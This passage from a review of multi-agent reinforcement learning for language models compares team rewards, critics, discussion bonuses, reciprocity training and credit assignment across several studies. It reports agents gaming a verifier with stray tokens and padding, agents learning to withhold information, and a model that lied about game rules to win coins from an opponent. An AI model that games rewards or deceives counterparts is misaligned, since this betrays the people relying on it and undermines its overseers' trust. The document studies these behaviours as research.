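| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.0 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 55.0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

The evidence for AT-GRPO's new grouping is strong. On all six coding and mathematics tests, ordinary GRPO made the team worse than the untrained team, while AT-GRPO made it better. The gap between the two methods was largest in Sokoban, where AT-GRPO scored 96% and ordinary GRPO scored 30%. On Sudoku and Plan-Path, however, ordinary GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO.

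The gap between teams and solo agents is harder to interpret. The solo puzzle agent chose its moves directly, while the team had an agent that could write code, and a short program can find a route across a grid very reliably. That probably explains much of the untrained team's lead on Plan-Path, 71% to 12%. In programming, the team could see what happened when its code ran on its own test, and the solo agent could not. Zhao and colleagues gave the solo agent extra turns, but these provided no new information, and its trained LiveCodeBench score fell from 25.7% to 16.8%. A better comparison would be a single agent that could write tests, run them and revise its code.

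On coding, training raised the untrained team's scores by at most about 5 points. The gains on AIME were larger, up to 20 points on the 2024 exam, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 20 points is about six more correct answers. The team and the solo agent also had different training budgets. A training round took about ten minutes for the coding team, twice as long as for the solo agent.

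The best evidence for training agents together comes from the smaller model on Plan-Path. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two team members separately, the members scored 11% and 14.5% alone and only 16% together. Training them as a team raised the score to 96%. One of the two wrote code, so access to code can't explain this result. Swapping the trained models' roles cut the score to 6%, so they had clearly specialized. However, an agent moved to an unfamiliar job might fail even if it were a good collaborator.

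The program's rewards may have given the agents too much help during training. On Plan-Path, for instance, the agent choosing the moves earned points for each move on a shortest path. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the training for the larger model with rewards only for solving the task and using the right format. Scores fell by 3 points on Sokoban and 4 on Plan-Path, and stayed the same on Sudoku.

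The paper also describes how the agents' behaviour in Sokoban changed. Before training, one agent planned a path for the box, and the other tried to follow that path itself and walked into a wall. After training, the second agent walked round behind the box and pushed it.

Larger teams did not clearly do better than the two-agent teams. In a separate experiment on AIME 2024, teams with several solvers and a judge improved as they grew, reaching 47.7% with seven agents, but the two-agent teams scored 50% to 57% on the same exam.

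### One policy or several

The agents on a team can share one policy, with each agent's role given in its prompt, or each role can have its own weights. A shared policy is trained on every agent's attempts. Separate policies allow more specialization, but each is trained only on its own role's attempts, and the developer has to store and train several models.

Zhao and colleagues argue that whether agents should share a policy depends on how much their roles have in common. Writing code and writing tests are different jobs, and for the smaller model, separate policies raised coding scores by an average of about 2.4 points. In mathematics, both agents need to reason about the problem, and the smaller model did better with a shared policy on OlympiadBench (39.6% versus 35.2%) and AIME 2024, but not on AIME 2025.

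This is a sensible hypothesis, but the larger model's results don't fit it well. That model did better with separate policies on both AIME exams and almost equally well either way on OlympiadBench. Separate policies also give the team twice as many weights, which could help even if the agents didn't specialize. The puzzle results are inconclusive because both versions solved nearly all the puzzles, except with the smaller model on Sokoban, where both scored about 10%.

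### What a critic adds

The methods described so far estimate the value of an action from how attempts turn out. This estimate is noisy when an attempt has many turns, because the final score also depends on everything that happens after the action, including later mistakes, teammates' choices and chance. For example, an agent might make an excellent first move but get a low score because its partner then plays badly.

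More samples reduce the noise, but the cost grows quickly. If n agents write K responses at every point over H turns, and the team follows up every joint response, the total number of responses is

nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1).

With two agents and four responses each time, the total is 8 responses for one turn, 40 for two and 680 for four. The extra responses also help less than the same number of independent ones would, because attempts that begin the same way tend to turn out similarly.

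A critic avoids some of this sampling by estimating how much reward is still to come. Calling this estimate V, the advantage of what the agents did at turn t is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(after the turn) − V(before the turn),

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1, there is no reward until the end, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after the first turn. That turn gets an advantage of +0.3. If the second turn then ruins everything and the final score is 0, it gets −0.7. Judged by the final score alone, both turns would look bad. The weakness is that a critic also has to learn, and a wrong estimate sends the agents in the wrong direction.

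Liu and colleagues, who had avoided critics in MAGRPO, tried two kinds in their 2026 study. A *centralized* critic reads every agent's history and makes one estimate for the team. A *decentralized* critic belongs to one agent and reads only that agent's history, which makes estimation harder. If the agent's half of a building looks fine, its critic has no information about whether the teammate has finished the other half or not started. Its estimates also go out of date as the teammate learns.

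They compared both kinds with MAGRPO on the two writing tasks (one turn), coding (two turns) and two building tasks in Minecraft (four turns). In the first building task, two agents with different materials built letters out of blocks. In the second, they built a house while fighting off spiders. Building scores measure how much the result overlaps with the plan.

| | Summaries | Introductions | Coding | Letters | House |
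|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, untrained | 30.3 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| Solo, trained with GRPO | 91.7 | 91.0 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| Solo, trained with a critic | 94.7 | 95.3 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| Best untrained pair | 22.7 | 57.0 | 62.5 | 18.7 | 46.1 |
| Pair, MAGRPO | 93.5 | 93.1 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Pair, decentralized critics | 95.4 | 94.1 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Pair, centralized critic | 95.2 | 95.0 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

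The choice of method hardly matters for one-turn writing tasks. In coding, MAGRPO and the centralized critic ended with equal performance, but MAGRPO took about 5,000 steps to stabilize and the centralized critic about 2,000. The centralized critic had its clearest advantage on the letters task, where the growing amount of computation had forced Liu and colleagues to cut MAGRPO to two samples per turn. Decentralized critics failed to stabilize on coding and both building tasks, even though they received information about the team's progress that such critics would not normally have.

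In coding, training with a centralized critic took 11.1 hours on a high-end graphics processor for about 8,400 samples, while MAGRPO took 4.5 hours despite using more samples, about 9,600. Training with decentralized critics took 13.4 hours.

These results are weak evidence that teams beat solo agents. The trained solo agent built the best houses. It lost on coding and letters, but although the models were similar in total size, it had only one turn, while the pairs had two or four with feedback in between. The test sets were also small, with 16 coding problems and two builds for each Minecraft task.

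### MAPoRL and rewards for discussion

The agents in all these experiments did different jobs, but Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL2*, trained agents that all did the same job. Each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over three turns. A majority vote decides the final answer.

The MAPoRL method uses a *verifier*, a model trained to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. In one version of the reward, an agent's reward for an answer combines the verifier's rating of that answer with the average rating of everyone's later answers. For example, if an agent's answer rates 0.2 and the answers in the next and final round average 0.8, its reward is 0.5 when both rounds count equally. An agent can therefore be rewarded for a wrong answer that leads to better ones. This is close to a team reward but not quite one, because the agents'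 rewards overlap without being identical.

Park and colleagues also added bonuses for useful discussion:

- An agent gains if it corrects its answer, with one bonus for following a correct majority and another for departing from a wrong one.
- It gains if it gave a correct answer and a wrong majority then became right, which is meant to reward persuasion.
- It gains if it gave a wrong answer and the majority then became right, on the theory that a wrong answer can contain a useful idea.

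The opposite changes carry equal penalties. The agent earns the last two bonuses if the majority changes its mind afterwards, even if the agent played no part in the change.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, untrained Phi-3 agents gained nothing overall from talking to each other. In the second turn, they corrected 10.2% of answers but changed 9.1% from right to wrong. Trained agents corrected 14.3% and changed only 2.3% from right to wrong. By the third turn, about 81% of the trained team's answers were right, compared with 64% of the untrained team's, even though the untrained team was allowed answers twice as long.

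Training taught the agents to revise an answer after seeing others, but it didn't make them better at mathematics. Given only the question, they still scored 60% to 61%. Revising well need not involve much reasoning about a teammate's argument, since an agent would also avoid many mistakes by keeping an answer that a teammate shares. Copying good discussions didn't teach the same skill. When Park and colleagues trained agents to imitate the best tenth of 12,800 discussions, accuracy in the third turn fell to 52.5%.

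The bonuses made only a modest difference. A bonus for following a correct majority raised agents' net gain from doing so to 19.2% of answers, up from 17.6%. Park and colleagues report that the persuasion bonus didn't help, but two columns of their results appear to be swapped, so its effect is unclear.

Agents also raised the verifier's score without reasoning better, by writing very short answers or adding stray tokens after the final answer. On a language task, when the reward required longer answers, they padded them with meaningless text. Park and colleagues added penalties for these tricks one by one.

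They argue that agents must train together to learn to collaborate, but their comparison with solo training uses a mathematical game, not language models. For example, suppose an agent working alone earns a reward of 0.6 per turn. Collaborating earns only 0.3 in the first turn, but if both agents do it, each earns 1 in the second. Over two turns, working alone earns 1.2, while offering to collaborate earns 1.3 if the partner does too and 0.9 if not. Collaborating therefore earns more on average only if the partner collaborates more than 75% of the time. An agent that trains with a fixed partner who collaborates 70% of the time will learn to work alone, whereas two agents that learn together can both come to collaborate.

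For language models, the missing comparison is with a single agent trained to revise its own answers over three turns. Access to tools might also matter more than training agents to discuss. Zhao and colleagues tested the same Phi-3 model on GSM8K in a team where one member could write and run code. That team scored 84.4% without training, while the trained MAPoRL agents scored 81.0%. Training the team with AT-GRPO raised its score to 88.7%.

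## Shared rewards, individual rewards and the incentive to hold back

Unlike an individual reward, a team reward gives an agent credit for helping a teammate. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to train the same team on the same task with each kind of reward. Jha and colleagues did this in the s3 study of November 2026, using the two tasks introduced earlier, pooling private numbers and searching a maze of rooms for the exit.

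### Identical agents without roles or turns

Each team in training consists of four copies of one model, with no leader, no roles and no speaking order. The four agents run at the same time, and each decides when to send and read messages, whereas in most of the experiments described so far, agents act in a fixed sequence or in rounds. When a message arrives, the program inserts a notice naming the sender, but the agent has to use its reading tool to see the contents. An agent that stops without using a tool goes idle and uses no tokens until another message wakes it.

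An agent reasoning at length might not notice a message until it was too late to use it. The program therefore generates text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens and inserts any waiting notices between them.

Identical agents could also coordinate through a fixed convention, such as agent_1 always going first. Jha and colleagues ruled this out by drawing new names from a pool of 64 for every attempt and shuffling the list of teammates each agent sees. In the maze, however, every agent sees a room's doors in the same order. Shuffling the doors for each agent would have spread the team out without any coordination.

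### Rewarding the team's best result

The reward for a team attempt is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance spent),

where S is 1 if at least one agent gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875. A team that succeeds after spending everything still scores 0.75, so any success beats any failure. Failed teams pay nothing for their tokens. If they did, a team that gave up immediately would score better than one that tried hard and failed.

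Training uses the team version of GRPO described earlier, with eight attempts at each problem. It leaves out the messages an agent received, so the agent never learns to reproduce a teammate's words.

The token penalty can have a large effect on training even when it changes the scores only slightly. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, four of them with 20% of the allowance and four with 40%. The scores are 0.95 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 0.025. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed. Once a team solves a problem reliably, training therefore pushes it to use fewer tokens.

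S depends only on the team's best result. Jha and colleagues argue that an average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which would encourage four agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree. When only the best result counts, three agents can report what they know and leave the answer to the fourth. Jha and colleagues also reject a sum, because it would value a larger team more just for its size.

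That objection to a sum does not apply to Jha and colleagues' own training runs, in which every team had four members. The sum of the members' scores is then always four times the average, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the four. They did not train teams on a sum or an average, so they argue for using the best result without having tested it against either. Rewarding the best result also lets members stay idle, since they get full credit for a teammate's success and save the team some tokens.

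### Pooling numbers

For the number task, Jha and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for 200 updates, each based on 256 team attempts. They compared it with two controls. In one, agents could still message each other, but each earned a reward only if its own list was correct. In the other, training imitated everything that successful teams had written and ignored the failures. All three versions had the same number of attempts to learn from. The test was 32 new problems, with six attempts at each:

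| | Success rate with four agents |
|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% |
| Team reward | 93.2% |
| Imitating successful teams | 34.9% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% |

Imitation copies redundant messages along with useful ones. It also learns nothing from failures, which made up about 97% of attempts at the start.

Training records show how the team reward produced such a large gain. At first, about half the teams had a member that never sent its number, and most of the rest exchanged direct messages. Teams then switched to broadcasts, which they often repeated, and by the end, in about 80% of teams, each agent broadcast exactly once. During the first half of training, on the same problem and with the same version of the model, the success rate of teams with one broadcast per agent was 30 percentage points higher than that of teams that conversed. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison between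 attempts, so it kept making the single broadcast more likely.

The agents also reasoned less before acting. An agent typically wrote 700 to 880 words of reasoning early in training, but only 65 near the end. The final teams used about 3% of their allowance.

Most of the remaining failures were copying errors. In 83% of the failed attempts from the second half of training, an agent had received every number but got one wrong, dropped or repeated one, or left the list unsorted. The example message in the prompt used the number forty-two, and a quarter of the misstated numbers across all three versions were forty-two.

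That prompt instructed the agents to share their own number, read their messages and keep track of who had sent what, and it included a sample broadcast. So the agents didn't have to discover this procedure from nothing. Training taught a weak model to carry it out quickly and reliably.

### How individual reward taught agents to stay silent

An agent already knows its own number, so it needs only its teammates' numbers to answer correctly. Sending its own number uses tokens and doesn't improve its answer. But if no agent sends its number, they all fail. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each party does better by holding back but all do worse when everyone does.

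The dilemma arises even among agents that share one set of weights, although a model that never shares its number makes every copy of itself fail. This happens because, with individual rewards, the algorithm compares all 32 agents from the eight attempts at a problem with each other, rather than comparing a silent team of copies with a talkative one. Late in training, agents that never sent anything were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did send. The silent agents had higher advantages on average, although their teams succeeded about 6 points less often. A team reward would have counted only the harm to the team.

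During training, the share of agents that read their messages before sending a number rose from about 20% to 48% with individual rewards but fell to 0.4% with the team reward. In the second half of training with individual rewards, 74% of failed teams had a member that never sent a message.

The agents do not seem to have stayed silent for selfish reasons. Those that never sent their number mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns, and in 47% they planned to send it. Many were interrupted by a message notice during their first turn, and after reading the message they went on dealing with their inbox instead. Late in training, 54% of the agents interrupted in this way never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. The silent agents may therefore have been more accurate because they received messages early, rather than because they stayed silent. Training reinforces any behaviour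 that tends to accompany a higher score, and individual rewards gave the agents no incentive to correct the lapse.

### Searching a maze

The maze has 391 rooms and 27 places where the exit could be. Visiting every room takes up to 780 moves, which is usually more than one agent can make with its 8,192 tokens.

Jha and colleagues used the larger Qwen3-1.7B for this task and first fine-tuned it on demonstrations from a smaller maze. In the demonstrations, a script controlled four explorers, which announced the branch they were about to take, reported branches they had finished and avoided branches others had claimed. Training then continued with reinforcement learning for 200 updates.

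For the comparison with best-of-N, they trained a solo agent on demonstrations of the same search without messages, then gave it the same problems, token allowance and number of individual attempts per update. They tested four independent copies of the resulting agent.

| Four agents | Success before reinforcement learning | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, with messages | 84.9% | 89.6% |
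| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team reward, without messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Independent solo agents | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Independent solo agents, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

The team did 19 points worse without messages, but this overstates how much the messages helped. The independent solo agents couldn't communicate either, and they did 10 points better than the team without messages. That team had started from demonstrations in which explorers chose branches partly by reading each other's claims. With no claims to read, its members tended to take the first door on the list and often missed exits behind the third. The solo agents spread out almost evenly across the first three doors simply because their outputs were random enough.

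A fairer estimate is the communicating team's lead of 9.4 points over the solo agents, but the evidence for it is borderline. The figures imply that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Jha and colleagues made two comparisons of this kind, so the standard Bonferroni correction doubles that probability to about 6%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. About 3 points of the lead also existed before reinforcement learning began, and the team had no lead without demonstrations.

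Messages did change how the agents searched. The overlap between the rooms that teammates visited was little more than half what it was in the team without messages. The communicating team was also about equally successful wherever the exit was. Messages helped mainly in the mazes where working through the doors in order would take longest. In those mazes, the communicating team's success rate was 34 points higher than that of the team without messages, but in the easiest fifth of mazes it was 6 points lower.

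All four agents announced a branch of the maze before reading anything, so 40% of their first claims duplicated a teammate's. They also sometimes reported that a branch was empty after exploring half of it or less, and 13% of these reports were about the branch that contained the exit. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

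Individual rewards did no harm in the maze. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit itself, so teammates' reports help it to earn its own reward. This is a good reason for an agent to read messages, but not for it to send them. The attempt ends as soon as anyone reaches the exit, and under individual rewards only that agent gets anything. An agent that reports an empty branch is therefore helping its rivals to win. (Claiming a branch is different, because it may keep them away.)

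The demonstrations are another possible explanation. They had already taught the agents to send both kinds of message, and the fine-tuned teams kept using the same two templates throughout training. Agents in the number task started without this habit. Training an individually rewarded maze team from the base model would help show whether the task removes the incentive to hold back or the demonstrations only masked it.

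### The same agents in larger teams

The models had trained in teams of four, and Jha and colleagues then tested them in larger teams. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the agents trained with a team reward.

| Agents | Numbers: lead over imitation | Numbers: lead over individual reward | Maze: lead over independent solo agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.3 | 80.7 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 7.3 |
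| 8 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | 17.7 | −1.6 |
| 16 | not reported (all versions did badly) | not reported (all versions did badly) | 0.0 |

On the number task, the agents still pooled everything about 55% of the time in teams of eight and about 18% in teams of twelve, although they had never had more than three teammates in training. The pooling formula predicts this decline.

Jha and colleagues report that with eight agents, those trained with the team reward solve over 25 times as many problems as those trained by imitation, the strongest baseline. Their figures imply about 105 successes in 192 attempts for the team reward and 4 for imitation. Two more successes for imitation would have cut the ratio to under 18, so the difference of 53 percentage points is a better guide to the size of the improvement.

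In the maze, the lead at six agents does pass the corrected test, though Jha and colleagues did not correct for testing several team sizes. With eight or more agents, independent search nearly always succeeded, which left little room for a lead. The practical benefit was smaller teams. Four communicating agents nearly matched six solo agents, and six nearly matched eight. However, an agent from the trained team did 8 points worse when working alone than an agent trained alone.

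All of these results come from small models and two tasks, with one training run for each version. The six test attempts per problem measure the luck involved in testing a particular trained model, but not how different the model would have been if Jha and colleagues had repeated the training. Reinforcement learning with several agents often varies a great deal between runs. The gap between team and individual rewards on the number task is so large that this variation is unlikely to reverse it, but the lead of 7 to 9 points in the maze is much less secure.

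### The Hugging Face replication

Hugging Face repeated the number task in November 2026 with the same small model, four agents, the same kind of reward and eight attempts per problem. The success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five updates to 82.3% in updates 71 to 75, according to *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The team solved 26 of 32 new problems. With so few problems, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 65% and 91%.

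The agents' behaviour changed in a similar way, but less completely. Broadcasts rose from 2.4 to 5.7 per attempt, but the share of teams in which every member broadcast exactly once rose only from 4% to 18%. Average token use per team fell from 12,800 to about 8,000. Jha and colleagues' teams used fewer than 8,000 after 200 updates, so the shorter run had probably reached the stage at which agents repeat themselves. A separate run with 50 updates and fewer attempts scored 60.9% on new problems.

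The replication confirms that the training works outside the group that invented it, and partly makes up for the original study's single training run. But it covers only the team reward and doesn't repeat the controls with individual rewards or imitation.

It also lacks a comparison with solo agents. 智东西 reports that the trained team succeeded 82.3% of the time with one attempt, against 37.5% for the early team with eight attempts, and used about a thirteenth of the tokens. That shows the value of training, but it only compares one team with another. A solo baseline wouldn't be meaningful on the number task anyway, because an agent on its own can only guess. In later posts, Hugging Face plans to use tasks that one agent can solve and to compare teams with solo agents on equal budgets.

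### When the agents' interests really conflict

A shared reward removes the dilemma in the number task because one developer trains every agent and can decide what each is rewarded for. This solution isn't available when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, without further training, in four simulated settings where several users shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

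Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied what training does in such cases. They used three games for two players, each with ten rounds:

- **Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.** Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt calls the choices A and B, so that the models are less likely to recognize the game.
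- **Split No-Comm.** The players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each can see what every item is worth to both of them.
- **Trust-and-Split.** The players divide ten coins. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each player sends a message and then proposes how many coins to take.

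In the games about splitting, the players get what they ask for if their requests fit within the total. Otherwise, the program divides the items in proportion to their requests. If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the player with the losing hand, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other gets coins worth 100, and the average is 50. Both players therefore gain in the long run if they take turns giving way. In any single round, though, the player with the losing hand can get 5 points by asking for all ten coins, which leaves its partner with 50 fewer.

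Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used *self-play*, in which copies of the same model fill every role, and gave each player its own score. Every model ended up greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative but became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, the players told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

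Greedy training can also teach deception. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI. The Qwen model started to win after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, to make its own hand look like the winner, and told its opponent to ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The same thing happened with GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though in only one training run. Both opponents were using low reasoning effort, and both are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a current model would be fooled. But they do show that rewarding an agent for its own score can be enough to make it exploitative, even if nobody asks it to be.

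### Cooperation on conditions

One remedy is to give both players a team reward equal to the sum of their scores. In Trust-and-Split, players trained this way averaged 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. But against a greedy player, they scored 17.5 and it scored 50.6. Training had taught them to let the other player have the coins whenever it valued them more, and they kept doing so even though the greedy player never did the same for them.

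The agents in the number task might have the same weakness. With the team reward, 95% of their messages eventually came on the sender's first turn, usually before it had read anything. An agent that always gives its number away will also give it to a partner that sends nothing back. This would matter among agents with different owners, though not in a team whose members share a goal.

Cooperation that can survive self-interest has to depend on how the partner behaves. A classic example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Piche and colleagues trained models to behave somewhat like this with *Advantage Alignment*, a method that Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. It changes the advantage that training uses. For player 1 in round t, the new value is

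A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k.

A₁ and A₂ are the two players' ordinary advantages. The number β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, which is slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight.

The sum measures how well things have been going for player 1. Training reinforces player 1's actions that benefit player 2 if the sum is positive, and those that hurt player 2 if it is negative. For example, suppose β and γ are 1 and player 1 gives up some coins, so that A₁(t) is −0.5 and A₂(t) is +1.5. If player 1's earlier advantages add up to +2, the new value is −0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = +2.5, and training encourages the gift. If they add up to −2, the value is −3.5, and training discourages it. Player 2 then does better by treating player 1 well, because player 1 tends to return good treatment.

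The formula multiplies two numbers, and two negatives give a positive product. When β was too large, agents could therefore increase the extra term by making their own results worse. Piche and colleagues used the smallest β that reliably kept agents from learning to be greedy, which ranged from 0.5 to 2 depending on the game.

They also made two changes for language models. They compared playthroughs that started from the same random seed, so that differences in score came from the players' choices and not the cards they were dealt. In half of the games, the opponent was an earlier version of the model, which made the agent less likely to adapt only to the latest version. The method needs both players' scores during training, but not afterwards.

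### Results in the three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 2.96 points per round when playing each other, where full cooperation earns 3. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term, the average fell to 1.0. Against a player that always defected, the trained agents lost the first round and then defected too.

In Split No-Comm, they averaged 109.8 with each other, about 86% of the maximum, compared with 82.5 for a pair of greedy players. Against a greedy player, they scored 82.0 and the greedy player scored 86.5. An unconditionally cooperative player scored only 68.3 against a greedy player, which scored 141.7.

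The Trust-and-Split results are the most informative because they cover agents trained in all three ways. Each entry is the average score of the agent named on the left.

| | Partner trained on the sum of scores | Greedy partner | Partner trained with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum of scores | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Greedy (trained on its own score) | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
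| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Each column shows which kind of agent does best with a given partner. With a partner trained on the sum of scores, a greedy agent scores slightly higher than any other kind, but greatly reduces its partner's score. With a partner trained by Advantage Alignment, a greedy agent gets 30.0 and a reciprocating one gets 41.6, so even an agent maximizing only its own score has a reason to cooperate. Piche and colleagues checked this by training a new agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, using ordinary reinforcement learning with the new agent's own score as the reward, and found that it learned to cooperate.

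The table also shows the drawbacks of this protection. Two agents that are certain to share a goal do better with the simple team reward, scoring 49.9 compared with 41.6 under Advantage Alignment. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also exploited unconditionally cooperative partners to some extent, scoring 44.9 to the partner's 37.1. Against a greedy agent, another greedy agent still does slightly better than any other kind, so agents in a population that starts out greedy have no immediate incentive to change.

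Part of the gap between 41.6 and 49.9 comes from failed training runs. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which implies an average of about 46 for the other six. Two runs also failed this way in Split No-Comm. Simply prompting a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

The method has worked only with Qwen models so far. Piche and colleagues also tried it on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using the settings they had chosen for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's outputs became malformed.

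## Working out what each agent contributed

A team reward gives teammates a reason to help one another, but it also gives a member that did nothing the same score as the member that solved the problem. *Credit assignment* means deciding how much each agent, turn or message contributed to a joint result. Good credit assignment should make useful behaviour easier to tell from luck and keep members from leaving the work to others. So far, it has usually raised scores by only a few points over a plain team reward.

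### What a team score leaves out

An idle agent gets a positive advantage whenever its team does better than the group's average and a negative one whenever the team does worse. If its output never affects the result, these advantages cancel out over many attempts. A team reward therefore neither encourages nor discourages idleness, so some other small pressure, such as a penalty for using tokens, can determine whether the agent stays idle.

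For useful agents, the problem is that their teammates' behaviour adds noise. Suppose good work by one agent raises the team's chance of success from 40% to 50%, and everything else depends on the others. It would take roughly 200 attempts with good work and 200 with bad work to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. A GRPO group often has only eight attempts, so training has to pick up the difference gradually, over many problems.

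### Removal credit and the Shapley value

One way to measure an agent's contribution is *removal credit*, which is the team's score minus the score the team would have got without that agent. Removal credit is a kind of counterfactual credit.

Suppose agent A alone solves 50% of a set of problems, agent B alone solves 10%, and together they solve 80%. Removing A lowers the score from 80% to 10%, so A's removal credit is 70 percentage points. Removing B lowers it to 50%, so B's is 30 points. These credits add up to 100 points, more than the team scored. The team's score is 20 points higher than the two solo scores combined (80 − 50 − 10), and removing either agent loses all 20 of those points, so removal credit counts them twice.

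The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, splits the shared part. Each agent's value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. If A joins first it adds 0.5, and if it joins second it adds 0.7.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal credit | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 | (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 | 0.8 |

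For a set N of n agents, where v(S) is the score of a smaller team S, agent m's Shapley value is

φₘ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with m) − v(S)],

summed over every team S that leaves m out. The first bracket is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before m.

The two measures differ most when agents can replace each other. If A and B can each solve every problem alone, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a removal credit of 0, even though removing both would leave every problem unsolved. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each. This matters for teams made of copies of one model, whose members can often do each other's jobs.

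The Shapley value is a fair way to divide a prize, but training has a different purpose. Suppose A improves from solving 50% of tasks alone to solving 70%, while the pair still solves 80%. A's Shapley value rises from 0.6 to 0.7 although the team has gained nothing, while A's removal credit doesn't change. If the pair improves to 90% instead, A's removal credit rises by 0.1 and its Shapley value by only 0.05. Removal credit therefore follows the team's score more closely, even though the agents' removal credits don't add up to that score.

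Removing one agent at a time also requires scoring far fewer teams than computing exact Shapley values. With ten agents, removal needs scores for the full team and the ten teams missing one agent, while exact Shapley values need scores for all 1,023 possible teams. The methods that researchers have used on language models all avoid scoring every possible team.

### Removing an agent: CCPO and SHARP

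The simplest of these methods is CCPO, from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026). It trains a thinker, which writes some reasoning, and a solver, which reads the reasoning and gives the answer. To measure what the thinker contributed, the solver also answers the question alone. The thinker's credit is 1 if the pair is right and the solver alone is wrong, 0 if both are right, and −1 if only the solver alone is right. Removing the solver would leave no answer to score, so the solver's reward is a mix of the pair's score and its own solo score, with more weight on the pair's score if the thinker has been helpful in the past.

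This takes one extra solver response for every team attempt. For four models trained with GRPO, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. That is 5 to 11 more correct answers, from one training run each. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, another mathematics test, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5.

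Removal credit may not have produced the gains, because the solver doesn't see the thinker's messages in its solo attempts, so those attempts contain no information about which message was better. Suppose all four team attempts at a problem succeed, while the solver alone is right twice and wrong twice. The thinker's credits are 0, 0, 1 and 1. CCPO then subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, which gives −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training therefore discourages two of the thinker's messages and encourages the other two because of the solo attempts they happened to be paired with, whereas ordinary GRPO would have neither encouraged nor discouraged any of them, since all four team attempts succeeded.

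Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score leaves the average update unchanged and can make it less noisy. But they compare this with using the raw team score, whereas GRPO already subtracts the group's average. The solver's mixed reward and luck may each explain some of the improvement.

The same paper also tests SEPO, a method that takes less compute, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings change each agent's reward only slightly, and the reward still depends mostly on whether the answer is correct. SEPO did about as well as CCPO, though agents trained on their own ratings could learn to inflate them.

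SHARP applies removal to larger teams. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a planner that splits up a question and hands the pieces to workers, which can search the web and run code. All of them share one policy. After an attempt, the program hides one worker's output, keeps everything else, and has the planner answer again. The worker's credit is the original score minus the new one. Its full reward is

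0.9 × team score + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × share of its tool calls that were valid.

In one example, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found 92%, and the planner gave that as the answer. When the worker's output was hidden, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned a credit of 1.

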